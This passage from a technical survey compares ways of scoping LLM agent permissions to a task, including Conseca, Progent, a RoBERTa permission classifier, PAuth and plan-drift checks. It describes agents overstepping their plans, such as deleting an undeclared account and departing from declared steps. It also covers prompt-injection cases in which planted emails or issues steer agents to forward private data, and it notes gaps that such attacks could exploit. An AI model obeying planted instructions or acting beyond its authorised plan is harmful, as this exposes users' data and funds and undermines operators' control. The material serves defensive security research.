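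The policy was still far from minimal. It allowed 73 actions for two new resources, including reading, writing and deleting the table's contents, although the plan only created an empty table. It also let Terraform assign any of the account's roles to the S3 service. The tool flagged that statement with a warning because it could not limit the permission to particular roles.

### Why a plan in words is different

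A deriver can work from a Terraform plan because fixed software carries the plan out. "Create a table" leads to a known set of operations, regardless of who wrote the plan or what the software has read. A plan in ordinary language has no fixed interpreter. Suppose the coding assistant plans to repair the failing build in repository A by reading the log, correcting the fault and opening a pull request. A deriver cannot look up the operations for "correct the fault", because the model will decide what to do only after reading the log. Even if the deriver guessed the right permissions, the plan would not make the agent keep to those steps.

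Agents often depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans and then work step by step with the plan in view. On a benchmark of software repairs, the models completed the declared steps in order in only 12% to 25% of runs. On one of two web-browsing benchmarks, the figure was 42% to 68%. The models followed longer plans less often, and they almost never completed software-repair plans of more than ten steps as declared.

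These figures are an imperfect guide to permissions. Carrying out the same steps in a different order would count as a failure, although it might need exactly the same access. But the test allowed any number of extra actions between the declared steps, and each of these could need a permission that the plan didn't indicate. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) also found plan violations in a study of 21,120 coding-agent runs, this time with plans that the researchers had supplied.

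Analysing the agent's own source code does not narrow its permissions to the task, because the code at the centre of an agent is a loop that runs whichever tool the model requests. IAM Policy Autopilot cannot follow calls whose names are chosen at run time, and an analysis that could follow them would have to include every available tool. The coding assistant would therefore get the same 39 tools for summarising an issue as for repairing a build.

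*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to read the source code of MCP servers and list the types of access each one needs, such as reading files or using the network. For 28 of 48 servers, the list was identical to a human-written one. A sandbox then enforces the list, and the user chooses which folders and web addresses to allow. In tests, the sandbox stopped a tampered maps server from contacting an attacker's address. It could not stop a different server from telling the agent to redirect a cryptocurrency transfer, because the agent was allowed to make transfers. Because the list covers everything a server might do for any task, it limits a compromised tool more than a misdirected agent.

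Some agents write their plans as programs, so the system that derives permissions has definite calls to analyse. At the start of the build repair, the model could write the code that fetches the log, but it could not write the correction until it had read the log.

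## Deriving permissions from the user's request

A user's request is complete before the agent reads anything else, so a deriver that works from the request can set the permissions before the agent encounters any planted text. If the deriver is a separate component, nothing the agent reads later can change those permissions. In the issue-summary example, a planted issue might lead the model to look for private code, but it could not add the permission to read that code.

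A request also shows the purpose of the work, unlike a role or a log. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting emails, which may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong in other circumstances. No fixed rule about deletion suits every task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that the effort that led organisations to settle for roles is no longer an obstacle with agents, because software can compute the permissions from the text of their tasks.

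The drawback is that requests are short, so the deriver has to predict which operations the work will involve, usually with a language model.

### Conseca: a policy for each request

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, separates the model that does the work from the model that writes the policy. The working model reads whatever the task requires. The policy-writing model receives only the user's request, the tool documentation and "trusted context" that the developer selects. In the prototype, this context included the user's name, the date and time, email addresses and categories, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files.

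For each tool function, the policy-writing model specifies whether the agent may call it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. Ordinary code then checks every action the agent proposes against these rules. No model takes part in this check, so an injected instruction cannot override it. When the code refuses an action, it gives the working model the reason.

One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples concerns a user called Alice, who asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and reply to the urgent ones. The policy includes these rules:

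- **Sending email:** allowed if the sender contains "alice", the recipient contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason is that the agent needs to send urgent replies to people on the work email list.
- **Deleting email:** never allowed, because the task does not involve deleting anything.

These rules are much tighter than general permission to use email, and they would block an injected instruction to send Alice's inbox to an ordinary outside address. But the sending rule shows that a plausible policy can be both too strict and too loose. It would block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down", yet allow any message to a colleague, whatever the body said, as long as the subject contained "urgent". The recipient rule is also looser than its stated reason, because an outside address such as eve@work.com.example.net contains "@work.com". Conseca depends on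 experts, or perhaps automated tools, to catch such mismatches.

In their conference talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian showed a similar policy for a request to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The policy allowed any recipient at the company. The trusted context listed people's addresses, but apparently not who was on call, so the policy could not restrict the recipient further.

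Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 computer tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a list of the files removed. They ran each task five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed permissive policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a fixed restrictive policy that blocked all changes, because every task required changing something.

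The agent therefore completed about as much work under Conseca as under the permissive policy. Both sometimes blocked actions that the task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the simple agent could not find another way. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out more generally in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permissions suited to one way of reaching a goal may not cover another.

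To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. The permissive policy did not prevent this. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but the test used only one planted message, and its wording was not designed to defeat Conseca.

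Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two fundamental limits. A policy can only be as good as the policy-writing model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the actions the task requires. The model also cannot foresee actions that depend on data it is not allowed to read. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the model has to write the rules without access to the email.

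Developers can reduce the second problem by trusting more context, but this gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Conseca also judges each action separately, so a rule that permits one email would also permit a large number of them.

Google has since added Conseca to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, as an optional setting that is off by default.

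### Progent: changing the policy during the work

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with unforeseen actions by letting the policy change as the agent works. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. A condition can require an exact value, a number below some limit, a member of a list or a match to a text pattern. The enforcer applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an explanation so that the agent can try again.

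In this language, two rules grant exactly the permissions that the issue summary needs. One allows the tool that lists issues and the other allows the tool that reads an issue, both only when the repository is A.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update without seeing the call's result, which an attacker may have written. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An injected instruction could influence this proposal, so Progent checks it before adopting it.

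Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and otherwise it is an expansion. To tell which, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. If one exists, the update needs approval, even if it also removes many other permissions. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

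In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the Slack account and send Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model restricts Slack messages to that account, which takes effect automatically because it narrows the permissions. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Sending email would need another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

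The solver compares sets of calls but doesn't check their purpose. In the example, the approved expansion briefly allowed Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker had tampered with the account lookup, the model might have restricted messages to the attacker's account instead, and the solver would also have classified that change as a narrowing.

### Progent's test results

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report results on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the Agent Security Bench (ASB). The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, acted as both the agent and the policy writer.

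For these headline results, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. It means that monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the results, which depended on GPT-4o writing good policies and seldom proposing harmful expansions. Further AgentDojo tests show what the other parts add:

- With only the initial policy and no updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so the user's request alone provided most of the protection.
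- Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, slightly below that of approving them all.
- When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. This reviewer was assumed to be security-conscious and to reject, for example, unrestricted permission to send money.

Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the updates, including an instruction to the model to permit whatever tools the attack needed. Even with automatic approval, these raised the attack rate only slightly. On AgentDojo, however, they had written a general rule that always allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools, so the deriver did not have to derive permissions for much of the agent's information gathering.

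AgentDojo is also an easy test of whether a policy still works when the agent's plan changes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, including some on GitHub. These tasks offer the agent more tools and average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

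Progent did badly on them. Even without an attack, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 53.3% with no defence to 6.7% with Progent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded, but attacks are easy to prevent when the agent can do very little. Li and colleagues explain that the policy model struggled to set accurate permissions for large sets of tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. With a simpler defence, which chooses the tools from the request and never changes them, GPT-4o completed 8.3% of tasks.

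Li and colleagues cite the 2025 paper, so they may have tested an earlier version of Progent. Their results still cast doubt on one of Progent's most attractive figures, that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Tasks whose requirements emerge gradually would probably need approval more often.

### Noyan's classifier for office tasks

Noyan treats the problem as classification. The deriver reads the task and gives a yes-or-no answer for each permission on a fixed list, rather than writing rules. The tasks come from a dataset Noyan released two months earlier in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). It contains 600 requests that a language model wrote for an imaginary company with six departments. Each request is labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database, sending external email or making web requests. An independent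 expert's labels agreed closely with the originals.

The main classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, received only instructions and six examples. A third classifier used simple word statistics.

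For each permission, a classifier gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold. Noyan's standard thresholds for RoBERTa were 0.7 for high-risk permissions, 0.5 for medium-risk and 0.3 for low-risk. The results in the table use these thresholds for both language models.

| Measure | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word statistics |
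|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.765 |
| Tasks with an over-grant | 23% | 42% | 33% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Average excess risk per task | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, and recall is the share of needed permissions that the classifier granted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Noyan calculates precision and F1 for each permission and averages them over all 15. Excess risk counts each unnecessary permission as 3 points if its risk is high, 2 if medium and 1 if low.

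RoBERTa and Haiku have practically equal F1 scores, and with only 100 test tasks the difference means nothing. But Haiku gave unnecessary permissions to almost twice as many tasks as RoBERTa, which withheld necessary permissions from almost twice as many as Haiku. F1 cannot show which model is better because it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Trading over-grants against under-grants

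The thresholds are where a designer makes that judgement. Suppose that a permission is needed with probability p, that withholding it when it is needed costs u, and that granting it when it is not needed costs o. Granting it has the lower expected cost when

p × u > (1 − p) × o, or equivalently p > o / (o + u).

If the classifier's confidences are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.7 weights an unnecessary grant about 2.3 times as heavily as a wrong refusal, and a threshold of 0.3 reverses the ratio. Noyan's thresholds therefore imply that an unnecessary grant is the worse mistake for a high-risk permission and a wrong refusal is worse for a low-risk one.

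Noyan tried six sets of thresholds, and four of them show the pattern.

| Thresholds for high, medium and low risk | RoBERTa: tasks with an under-grant | RoBERTa: excess risk | Haiku: tasks with an under-grant | Haiku: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 10% | 2.88 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 21% | 0.63 | 11% | 1.12 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 14% | 0.91 |
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.42 | 22% | 0.67 |

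Removing the last few refusals adds a lot of excess risk. Moving Haiku from the second row to the first fixed the under-grants in one task out of 100 but more than doubled the excess risk. The choice of model also depends on how many refusals an organisation will tolerate. RoBERTa is safer if about a fifth of tasks can fail or wait for a person. Otherwise, Haiku is better, since in the third row it had fewer under-granted tasks and less excess risk than RoBERTa at its loosest setting.

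Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use, requiring under-grants in fewer than 10% of tasks and a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met it. RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.941 with the strictest thresholds, but then 27% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Replacing the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of approved cases helped. Precision was then 0.940, but under-grants occurred in 18% of tasks, still well above the limit.

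*CAPMAS* (2026) presents a different kind of predictor with the same trade-off. It searches a catalogue for the permissions most relevant to a request and grants up to a set number. No request in the test needed more than three. With a cap of three, the system found every necessary permission for 67.7% of requests, and 40.2% of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. These figures rose to 90.9% and 75.6% with a cap of 10, and to 96.9% and 95.4% with a cap of 60. Agents can give up permissions before passing work to one another, which reduces the excess, but the first agent still starts with all of it.

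Noyan argues that a better classifier would not help much, because the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's over-grants and about a third of its excess risk at the recommended thresholds (third row). That permission covers both harmless and highly sensitive records. Splitting it in two would let the system grant access to only the harmless records. This would probably reduce the damage from over-grants, but it would give the classifier more decisions to make. It would not obviously help with under-grants, which were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions.

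### How much access the classifier removed

Noyan's design has three layers: the classifier, a ceiling for each department, and a set of rules that bans certain combinations. The agent receives a permission only if all three layers allow it.

Noyan measured the benefit by adding up the risk points of the permissions that each layer removed. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of these points, and ceilings with the classifier removed 84.4%. Starting from all 15 permissions makes the reductions look larger, since few organisations would give every agent every permission. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the points that the department ceilings left in place.

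This measure counts every refusal in a system's favor, even a wrong one, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. A perfect deriver would have scored no more than about 86%, because the permissions that the classifier correctly granted accounted for about 4.4 points per task. The 84.4% is close to the best possible result for removing excess permissions, but the combined system withheld needed permissions in 23% of tasks.

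The ceilings added only 0.2 percentage points to the classifier's result. This increase came from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission that the classifier had granted and the task needed, so the ceilings did slight harm on legitimate requests. They would be useful for limiting the damage when the classifier is wrong or an attacker has bypassed it.

### Forbidden combinations

The third layer contains three rules that Noyan wrote by hand from the imaginary company's policy document. They are meant to stop an agent from reading sensitive data and then sending it out:

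- An agent that can read a database may not make web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- An agent that can read a database may not send external email, except in four departments whose work requires it.
- An agent that can read uploaded files may not make web requests in any department.

At all six threshold settings, these rules removed none of the permissions that RoBERTa had chosen. Without the exceptions, the first two rules removed permissions in seven of the 100 test tasks, and six of the seven removals were wrong.

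Noyan then tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it and the agent had received everything its department's ceiling allows. The rules reduced the ceiling's risk points by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and did not reduce them in the other three. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics.

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 were refused unnecessarily, because they did not use both of the permissions that the rule forbids combining. A Security task might need a web request and no database access, but the department's ceiling included both, so the rule blocked the agent from making web requests. Noyan concludes that the enforcer should apply such rules while the agent works, refusing the second permission only after the agent has used the first. This would avoid nearly all the unnecessary refusals, but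 Noyan has not tested it.

### What each design trusts

All three designs move trust away from the agent, but they place it in different people and components.

| Design | What it trusts | Attacks in its own tests | Main gaps in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request, the developer's choice of context, and the model that writes the policy | One planted email | Instructions hidden in trusted context, such as file names |
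| Progent | The request, the model that writes the first policy, and whoever approves expansions | Two benchmarks and three attacks on the policy updates | How well ordinary users judge expansions |
| Noyan's classifier | The task description, the classifier, and the systems that assign tasks and issue credentials | None | Misleading task descriptions, and departments absent from the training data |

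Progent relies on the model least after the work begins, since the model cannot add permissions by itself. A person or a human-written rule must decide whether to allow each expansion. Noyan's classifier needs no such decision, but if it grants too few permissions, it cannot correct the mistake during the work. It controls whole tools, whereas Conseca and Progent can limit a tool to one recipient or repository. Neither of the latter two studies tried to authorise exact arguments across several servers.

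Noyan concludes from the small model's success that agents could become more capable without the classifier having to keep pace. Many schemes for controlling AI rely on a weaker, trusted model to supervise a stronger one, which becomes harder as the gap between them grows. Noyan's classifier reads the user's request instead and never has to assess the agent's behaviour. The conclusion is plausible for tasks like those in the dataset, where the request makes clear what access is needed. But as agents improve, people will probably give them longer and vaguer tasks, and even a better classifier cannot recover details that the request does not contain. A compromised agent could also misuse the permissions it legitimately receives.

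The most important shared assumption is that the request really comes from the user. Shi and colleagues state this explicitly, but Noyan warns that an attacker may be able to influence the task description, in which case the classifier would grant whatever the altered description appears to need. The attacker wouldn't have to break into anything. A developer might paste a stranger's bug report into the request, or a team might set up the coding assistant to start work on every new GitHub issue automatically. Whoever wrote the issue would then be writing the text from which the deriver computes the agent's permissions.

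## Authorising exact operations instead of whole tools

Permission to use a tool usually leaves the details of each call to the agent. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, a bank that relies on OAuth scopes can only give the agent permission to transfer any amount to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the tool ("transfer") the operator, its arguments ($100 and Bob) the operands, and the two together an operation. A general right to push to repository A therefore covers many operations, one for each change the agent could push.

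Progent's policies can also restrict a tool's arguments, but a model has to write a new rule for any value that becomes known only during the task.

### Why finer scopes fall short

One remedy is a narrower scope, such as "transfer up to $500", but Sharma and colleagues object that the number of scopes would become unmanageable. A bank that offered a separate scope for each of 1,000 recipients and every amount up to $500 in whole cents would need 50 million of them. Broader ranges would reduce the number, but an agent asked to pay $100 could then pay $499.

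Some amounts also aren't known when the user gives consent. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, nobody can write the amount into a scope until Citi reports the balance.

A system could authorise exact operations by asking the user to approve each call with its actual arguments. However, Sharma and colleagues argue that users cannot practically check a stream of low-level calls and so turn on automatic approval.

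### Rich Authorization Requests

*RFC 9396*, an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), solves part of this problem. It defines Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), which let an application describe the access it wants in structured fields as well as named scopes. Its main example is a request to pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A, which includes the merchant's account number. The authorization server, which issues tokens, shows the user these details and asks for consent. It then attaches the approved details to the token, and the bank enforces them.

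RAR doesn't need a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient, because the application fills these in as fields. When the details of a single payment are already known, RAR can authorise that payment and nothing else.

RAR still has trouble with values that become known only after the agent starts working. The authorization server can add details while the user is giving consent, such as which accounts the application may read. But for the Citi payment, the agent would have to read the balance first and then request permission to pay, say, $100. The user would have to consent a second time and check the division, because the request contains only the result. Sharma and colleagues argue that in a task with many steps, RAR amounts to approving every call.

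RAR also lets each service define its own fields, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request is for more access than another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that applications have to learn these fields through separate agreements, and proposes a way to look them up. Another draft, the IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), puts a whole policy inside the request, for example allowing amounts of up to 50 before 6 pm. This works when the exact amount isn't known in advance, but the agent could choose any amount within the limit.

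### How PAuth checks a call

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, treats the task itself as the authorization. They compare it to buying a house through an escrow company. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector, the seller and others as the contract requires, without asking the buyer to approve each step. In PAuth, the agent plays the part of the escrow company, but the servers do not trust it and check every call against the "contract". The process has five steps:

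1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it, and each server involved receives a copy.
2. A language model on each server translates the task into a short program that calls the available tools. The program must follow a restricted grammar, which has no open-ended loops. If it breaks the grammar, the model gets two more attempts, after which the server authorises nothing.
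3. Ordinary code extracts a "slice" for each of the server's own tools. The slice specifies the expected call, how to compute each argument, and any conditions that must hold. The server never runs the program itself.
4. When a server answers a call, it signs a record containing the result and the computation that produced it. The agent can carry this record to another server but cannot forge or change it.
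5. The server receiving the next call checks the signatures, computes the expected arguments from the signed values, and compares them with the actual ones.

Let E be the set of signed values that a server has verified. Suppose a slice has a condition c and expects arguments e₁, …, eₙ, each of which may depend on E. A call with arguments v₁, …, vₙ passes if

c(E) is true and vᵢ = eᵢ(E) for every i.

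If the call matches no slice, the server asks the user whether to allow that exact call.

For the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Chase expects one transfer of Citi.getBalance(user) / 4 from the user's Chase account to their Citi account. The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi returns a signed record of $400. Chase verifies Citi's signature, divides by four, and accepts a transfer of $100 to the Citi account. If the agent tries to send $101 to Citi, or $100 to anyone else, Chase asks the user first, whereas an ordinary transfer scope would have allowed both.

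Slices can also include conditions. In another version of the task, the user wants to pay a quarter of the balance only if the balance exceeds $1,000. The slice then authorises a payment of exactly $300 if the balance is $1,200, and no payment if it is $400.

### The AuthBench results

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built from AgentDojo's four task suites and a new suite of five shopping tasks that involve both an online shop and a bank. Of AuthBench's 100 tasks, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five, so approving each call by hand would be tedious.

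The evaluation replayed the correct calls for each task and then sent 634 altered ones. Some changed a sensitive argument, such as the amount or recipient of a payment. Others used a tool the task did not need or were meant to skip a condition. The evaluation did not use planted instructions to make an agent misbehave, so the results don't depend on how well a particular attack works on a particular model.

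PAuth accepted the correct calls for all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, meaning that it would ask the user. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent system. There, each suite ran as a separate MCP server with its own signing key, and the signed records travelled over a network instead of through shared memory. This second deployment shows the method does not depend on AgentDojo's software, but it used the same tasks and simulated data.

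The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they seem, because once a slice is correct, an exact comparison is bound to reject a changed amount or recipient. Translating the tasks into correct slices is harder for the model. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did so for all 100 tasks, and two authors checked the resulting slices by hand. Three other models made no errors on the subsets of tasks they tried. Still, no errors in 100 tasks is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% on similar tasks.

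None of the three kinds of altered call repeated a correct one. The rules that PAuth compiles from a slice do not include a count of earlier calls, so a bank would apparently need its own protection against an agent that makes the same $100 payment twice. Sharma and colleagues leave it to the servers to prevent a related problem, in which an agent replays an authorised call from a different session.

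### Tasks that leave something out

PAuth accepted all 100 tasks only after Sharma and colleagues reworded some of them. With the original wording, 71 passed without prompting the user. Five of these were the shopping tasks, which were written to be self-contained. The other 66 came from the 95 AgentDojo tasks, a pass rate of about 69%. The 29 tasks that didn't pass referred to information stored elsewhere or omitted a detail. For example, one asked the agent to update the rent payment without giving the new amount. When a slice lacks a value, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no real value can match, so the server asks the user.

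Sharma and colleagues consider ambiguity a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much even when a task is clear. This criticism of OAuth is fair, but PAuth reduces prompts only for tasks that specify their operations. When the coding assistant fixes a failing build, the content of the change depends on the model's judgement, so a PAuth server would probably have to ask the user about every push. Even reading all the open issues in repository A would be awkward, because the server's program has no loops and would have to assume a maximum number of issues.

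Tasks that seem clear can also require guesses. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice searches the ten most recent transactions, takes the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00, and authorises a refund to its sender. The slice doesn't check that the sender is the friend, so someone else who had paid the same amount might receive the refund. The bank's signature proves that the bank returned the transaction, but not that the model chose the right one.

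### Errors in review and translation

PAuth relies on the user to review each task carefully before signing it. This review matters most when the agent fills in missing details. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a report to the third address in a contacts file. To avoid a later prompt, the agent can look up the address, insert it into the task, highlight it, and ask the user to sign the new text. If an attacker has tampered with the file, the highlighted address may be the attacker's, and only the user could catch this by reviewing the task. Reviewing one task is still easier than checking every call, especially if the task has many intermediate values.

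Each server's model must also translate the signed task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that most translation errors would only cause extra prompts, because PAuth blocks anything that a rule does not permit. An error would allow an unwanted call only if the faulty rule happened to match that call's arguments, which they consider extremely unlikely because there are so many possible account numbers and amounts.

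This reply is convincing when the error is a garbled account number, but less so when the error widens a rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that a language model often dropped conditions when translating access rules into code. If Chase's model dropped the condition that the Citi balance must exceed $1,000, a $100 payment from a $400 balance would pass without a prompt. The agent and the server might also make the same mistake in reading a task, and the wrong call would then match the wrong slice.

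A server could avoid model errors by using fixed patterns. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), ordinary code extracts the permitted action from the task, with one pattern for each expected form of request. A task that matches no pattern authorises nothing. This is predictable, but it works only for requests whose wording the developers anticipated.

### Servers that do not take part

A server can adopt PAuth without waiting for others, but servers that have not adopted it do not enforce its checks. This can also affect servers that have. If Citi did not sign its balances, for example, Chase could not verify that a payment was a quarter of the balance and would have to ask the user. An organisation can place a trusted proxy in front of a website that does not support PAuth. The proxy performs the checks and holds the OAuth token, so the protection depends on the proxy's own security.

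Each participating server must read the whole task to work out which calls to expect, which reduces the user's privacy. The financial cost is a smaller concern. In the tests, the model's translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, although every server has to pay this. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an early draft, avoids sharing the user's words. Instead, the agent submits a structured list of proposed operations, and a token then records the confirmed authorization for a specific operation.

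An authorised call can also return a resource that gives the agent new powers, such as a new account. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes quarantining such resources until someone authorises their use, because permission to create an account does not specify what the agent may do with it.

### A user's gesture as the grant

Sharma and colleagues trace PAuth's principle to earlier work on phones and browsers. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed treating a user's ordinary actions as grants of permission. Experimental systems such as CapDesk and Polaris already did this for files, giving a program access only to the file the user picked. Roesner and colleagues extended the idea to cameras, location, contacts and other resources.

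Their design uses "access control gadgets", which are buttons that an application displays but the system controls. When the user clicks a camera gadget, the system takes one photo and passes it to the application, which never gains general access to the camera. The click itself grants permission, so the user sees no separate prompt. To keep clicks genuine, the system prevents applications from faking them or covering part of a gadget. It also activates a gadget only after the gadget has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds.

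Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android applications and concluded that 95 could work with least privilege under this design. They also estimated that it would eliminate 36 of 44 known Chrome vulnerabilities involving access to users' resources, and 25 of 26 in Firefox. A malicious application could still trick people into clicking, for instance by using location buttons as the squares in a game of tic-tac-toe.

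A click on a camera gadget has a fixed meaning, so the system does not have to infer what the user wants. PAuth can handle far more varied requests but must rely on a model to interpret them.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, stays closer to Roesner and colleagues' approach. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the final checkout and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", an interface that must not use a language model. A cryptographic hash ties the approval to that checkout, so the agent cannot change the items or price afterwards. Mastercard has released a related specification called Verifiable Intent.

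A user who will be absent signs a set of constraints in advance, and ordinary code checks the eventual purchase against them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts the constraints, so it must first repeat its understanding of the request for the user to approve. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm. Code can easily check the $1,000 limit, but someone has to translate "close to the main stage" into particular seats or sections.

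## Holding an agent to the plan it declares

PAuth's exact checks work when the task itself specifies the operations, but a task like "fix the failing build" does not. The agent's declared plan supplies some of the missing detail by breaking the repair into concrete steps, and a deriver can match each step to a permission.

A plan also lets the user approve the work once, instead of judging each call without knowing what will follow. The enforcer can then detect any action outside the approved plan, even one the agent's role would allow. Each permission can also last only as long as the step that needs it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that works out a total with a calculator and then emails the result. If the agent receives the email tool only for the second step, an injected instruction cannot make it send an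 email during the first.

These benefits depend on how strictly the system holds the agent to its plan. Looser designs check the agent's actions against an approved list, and the two most developed examples are a tutorial and a product description. Stricter designs turn the plan into a program that ordinary software runs, and researchers have tested several of these designs.

### Declare, approve, execute, verify

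Microsoft's *Tutorial 48* explains how to do this with the Agent Governance Toolkit, a software package for controlling agents. Its example is a payment agent, which goes through four stages:

1. **Declare.** The agent lists the actions it plans to take, here reading a balance and transferring at most 1,000. The declaration expires after five minutes.
2. **Approve.** A person or an automated reviewer approves the list.
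3. **Execute.** The toolkit checks each action against the ordinary policy and then against the plan.
4. **Verify.** A final report compares the planned actions with the ones the agent took.

An action outside the plan counts as "drift", and the operator chooses how the toolkit responds. One setting refuses the action, and another also requires a new declaration. The default, "soft_block", lets the action proceed but records it, raises an alert and lowers the agent's trust score, so the plan serves to monitor the agent rather than limit its permissions. In the example, the agent tries to delete an account, which it never declared, and the default setting allows it. The report then lists the deletion as unplanned and the transfer as missed, but still gives the plan's final state as "completed". An alert may help operators identify plans that are too narrow, but it cannot restore the deleted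 account.

The toolkit also checks an action against a plan only if the action includes the plan's identifier. To make the plan binding, an operator must therefore ensure that the agent cannot act without an identifier.

When an agent delegates work, the toolkit requires the sub-agent's plan to contain only actions that are in the parent agent's plan. For example, an agent that plans to read a balance, transfer funds and write a report can delegate just the report to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent's plan adds a deletion, the toolkit rejects it. The same rule should apply to limits on each action, since a sub-agent that may transfer up to 5,000 has more authority than a parent that may transfer up to 1,000.

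Drift checks cannot catch a bad step that is already in the plan, such as one added by a planted instruction. *PlanGuard* (2026) addresses this by comparing the agent's actions with a reference plan, which a separate model writes from only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. The enforcer therefore holds the agent to another model's interpretation of the task rather than to the agent's own declared plan. Because models vary in how they carry out the same request, exact matching is only the first of two checking stages.

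### Turning approval into a signed token

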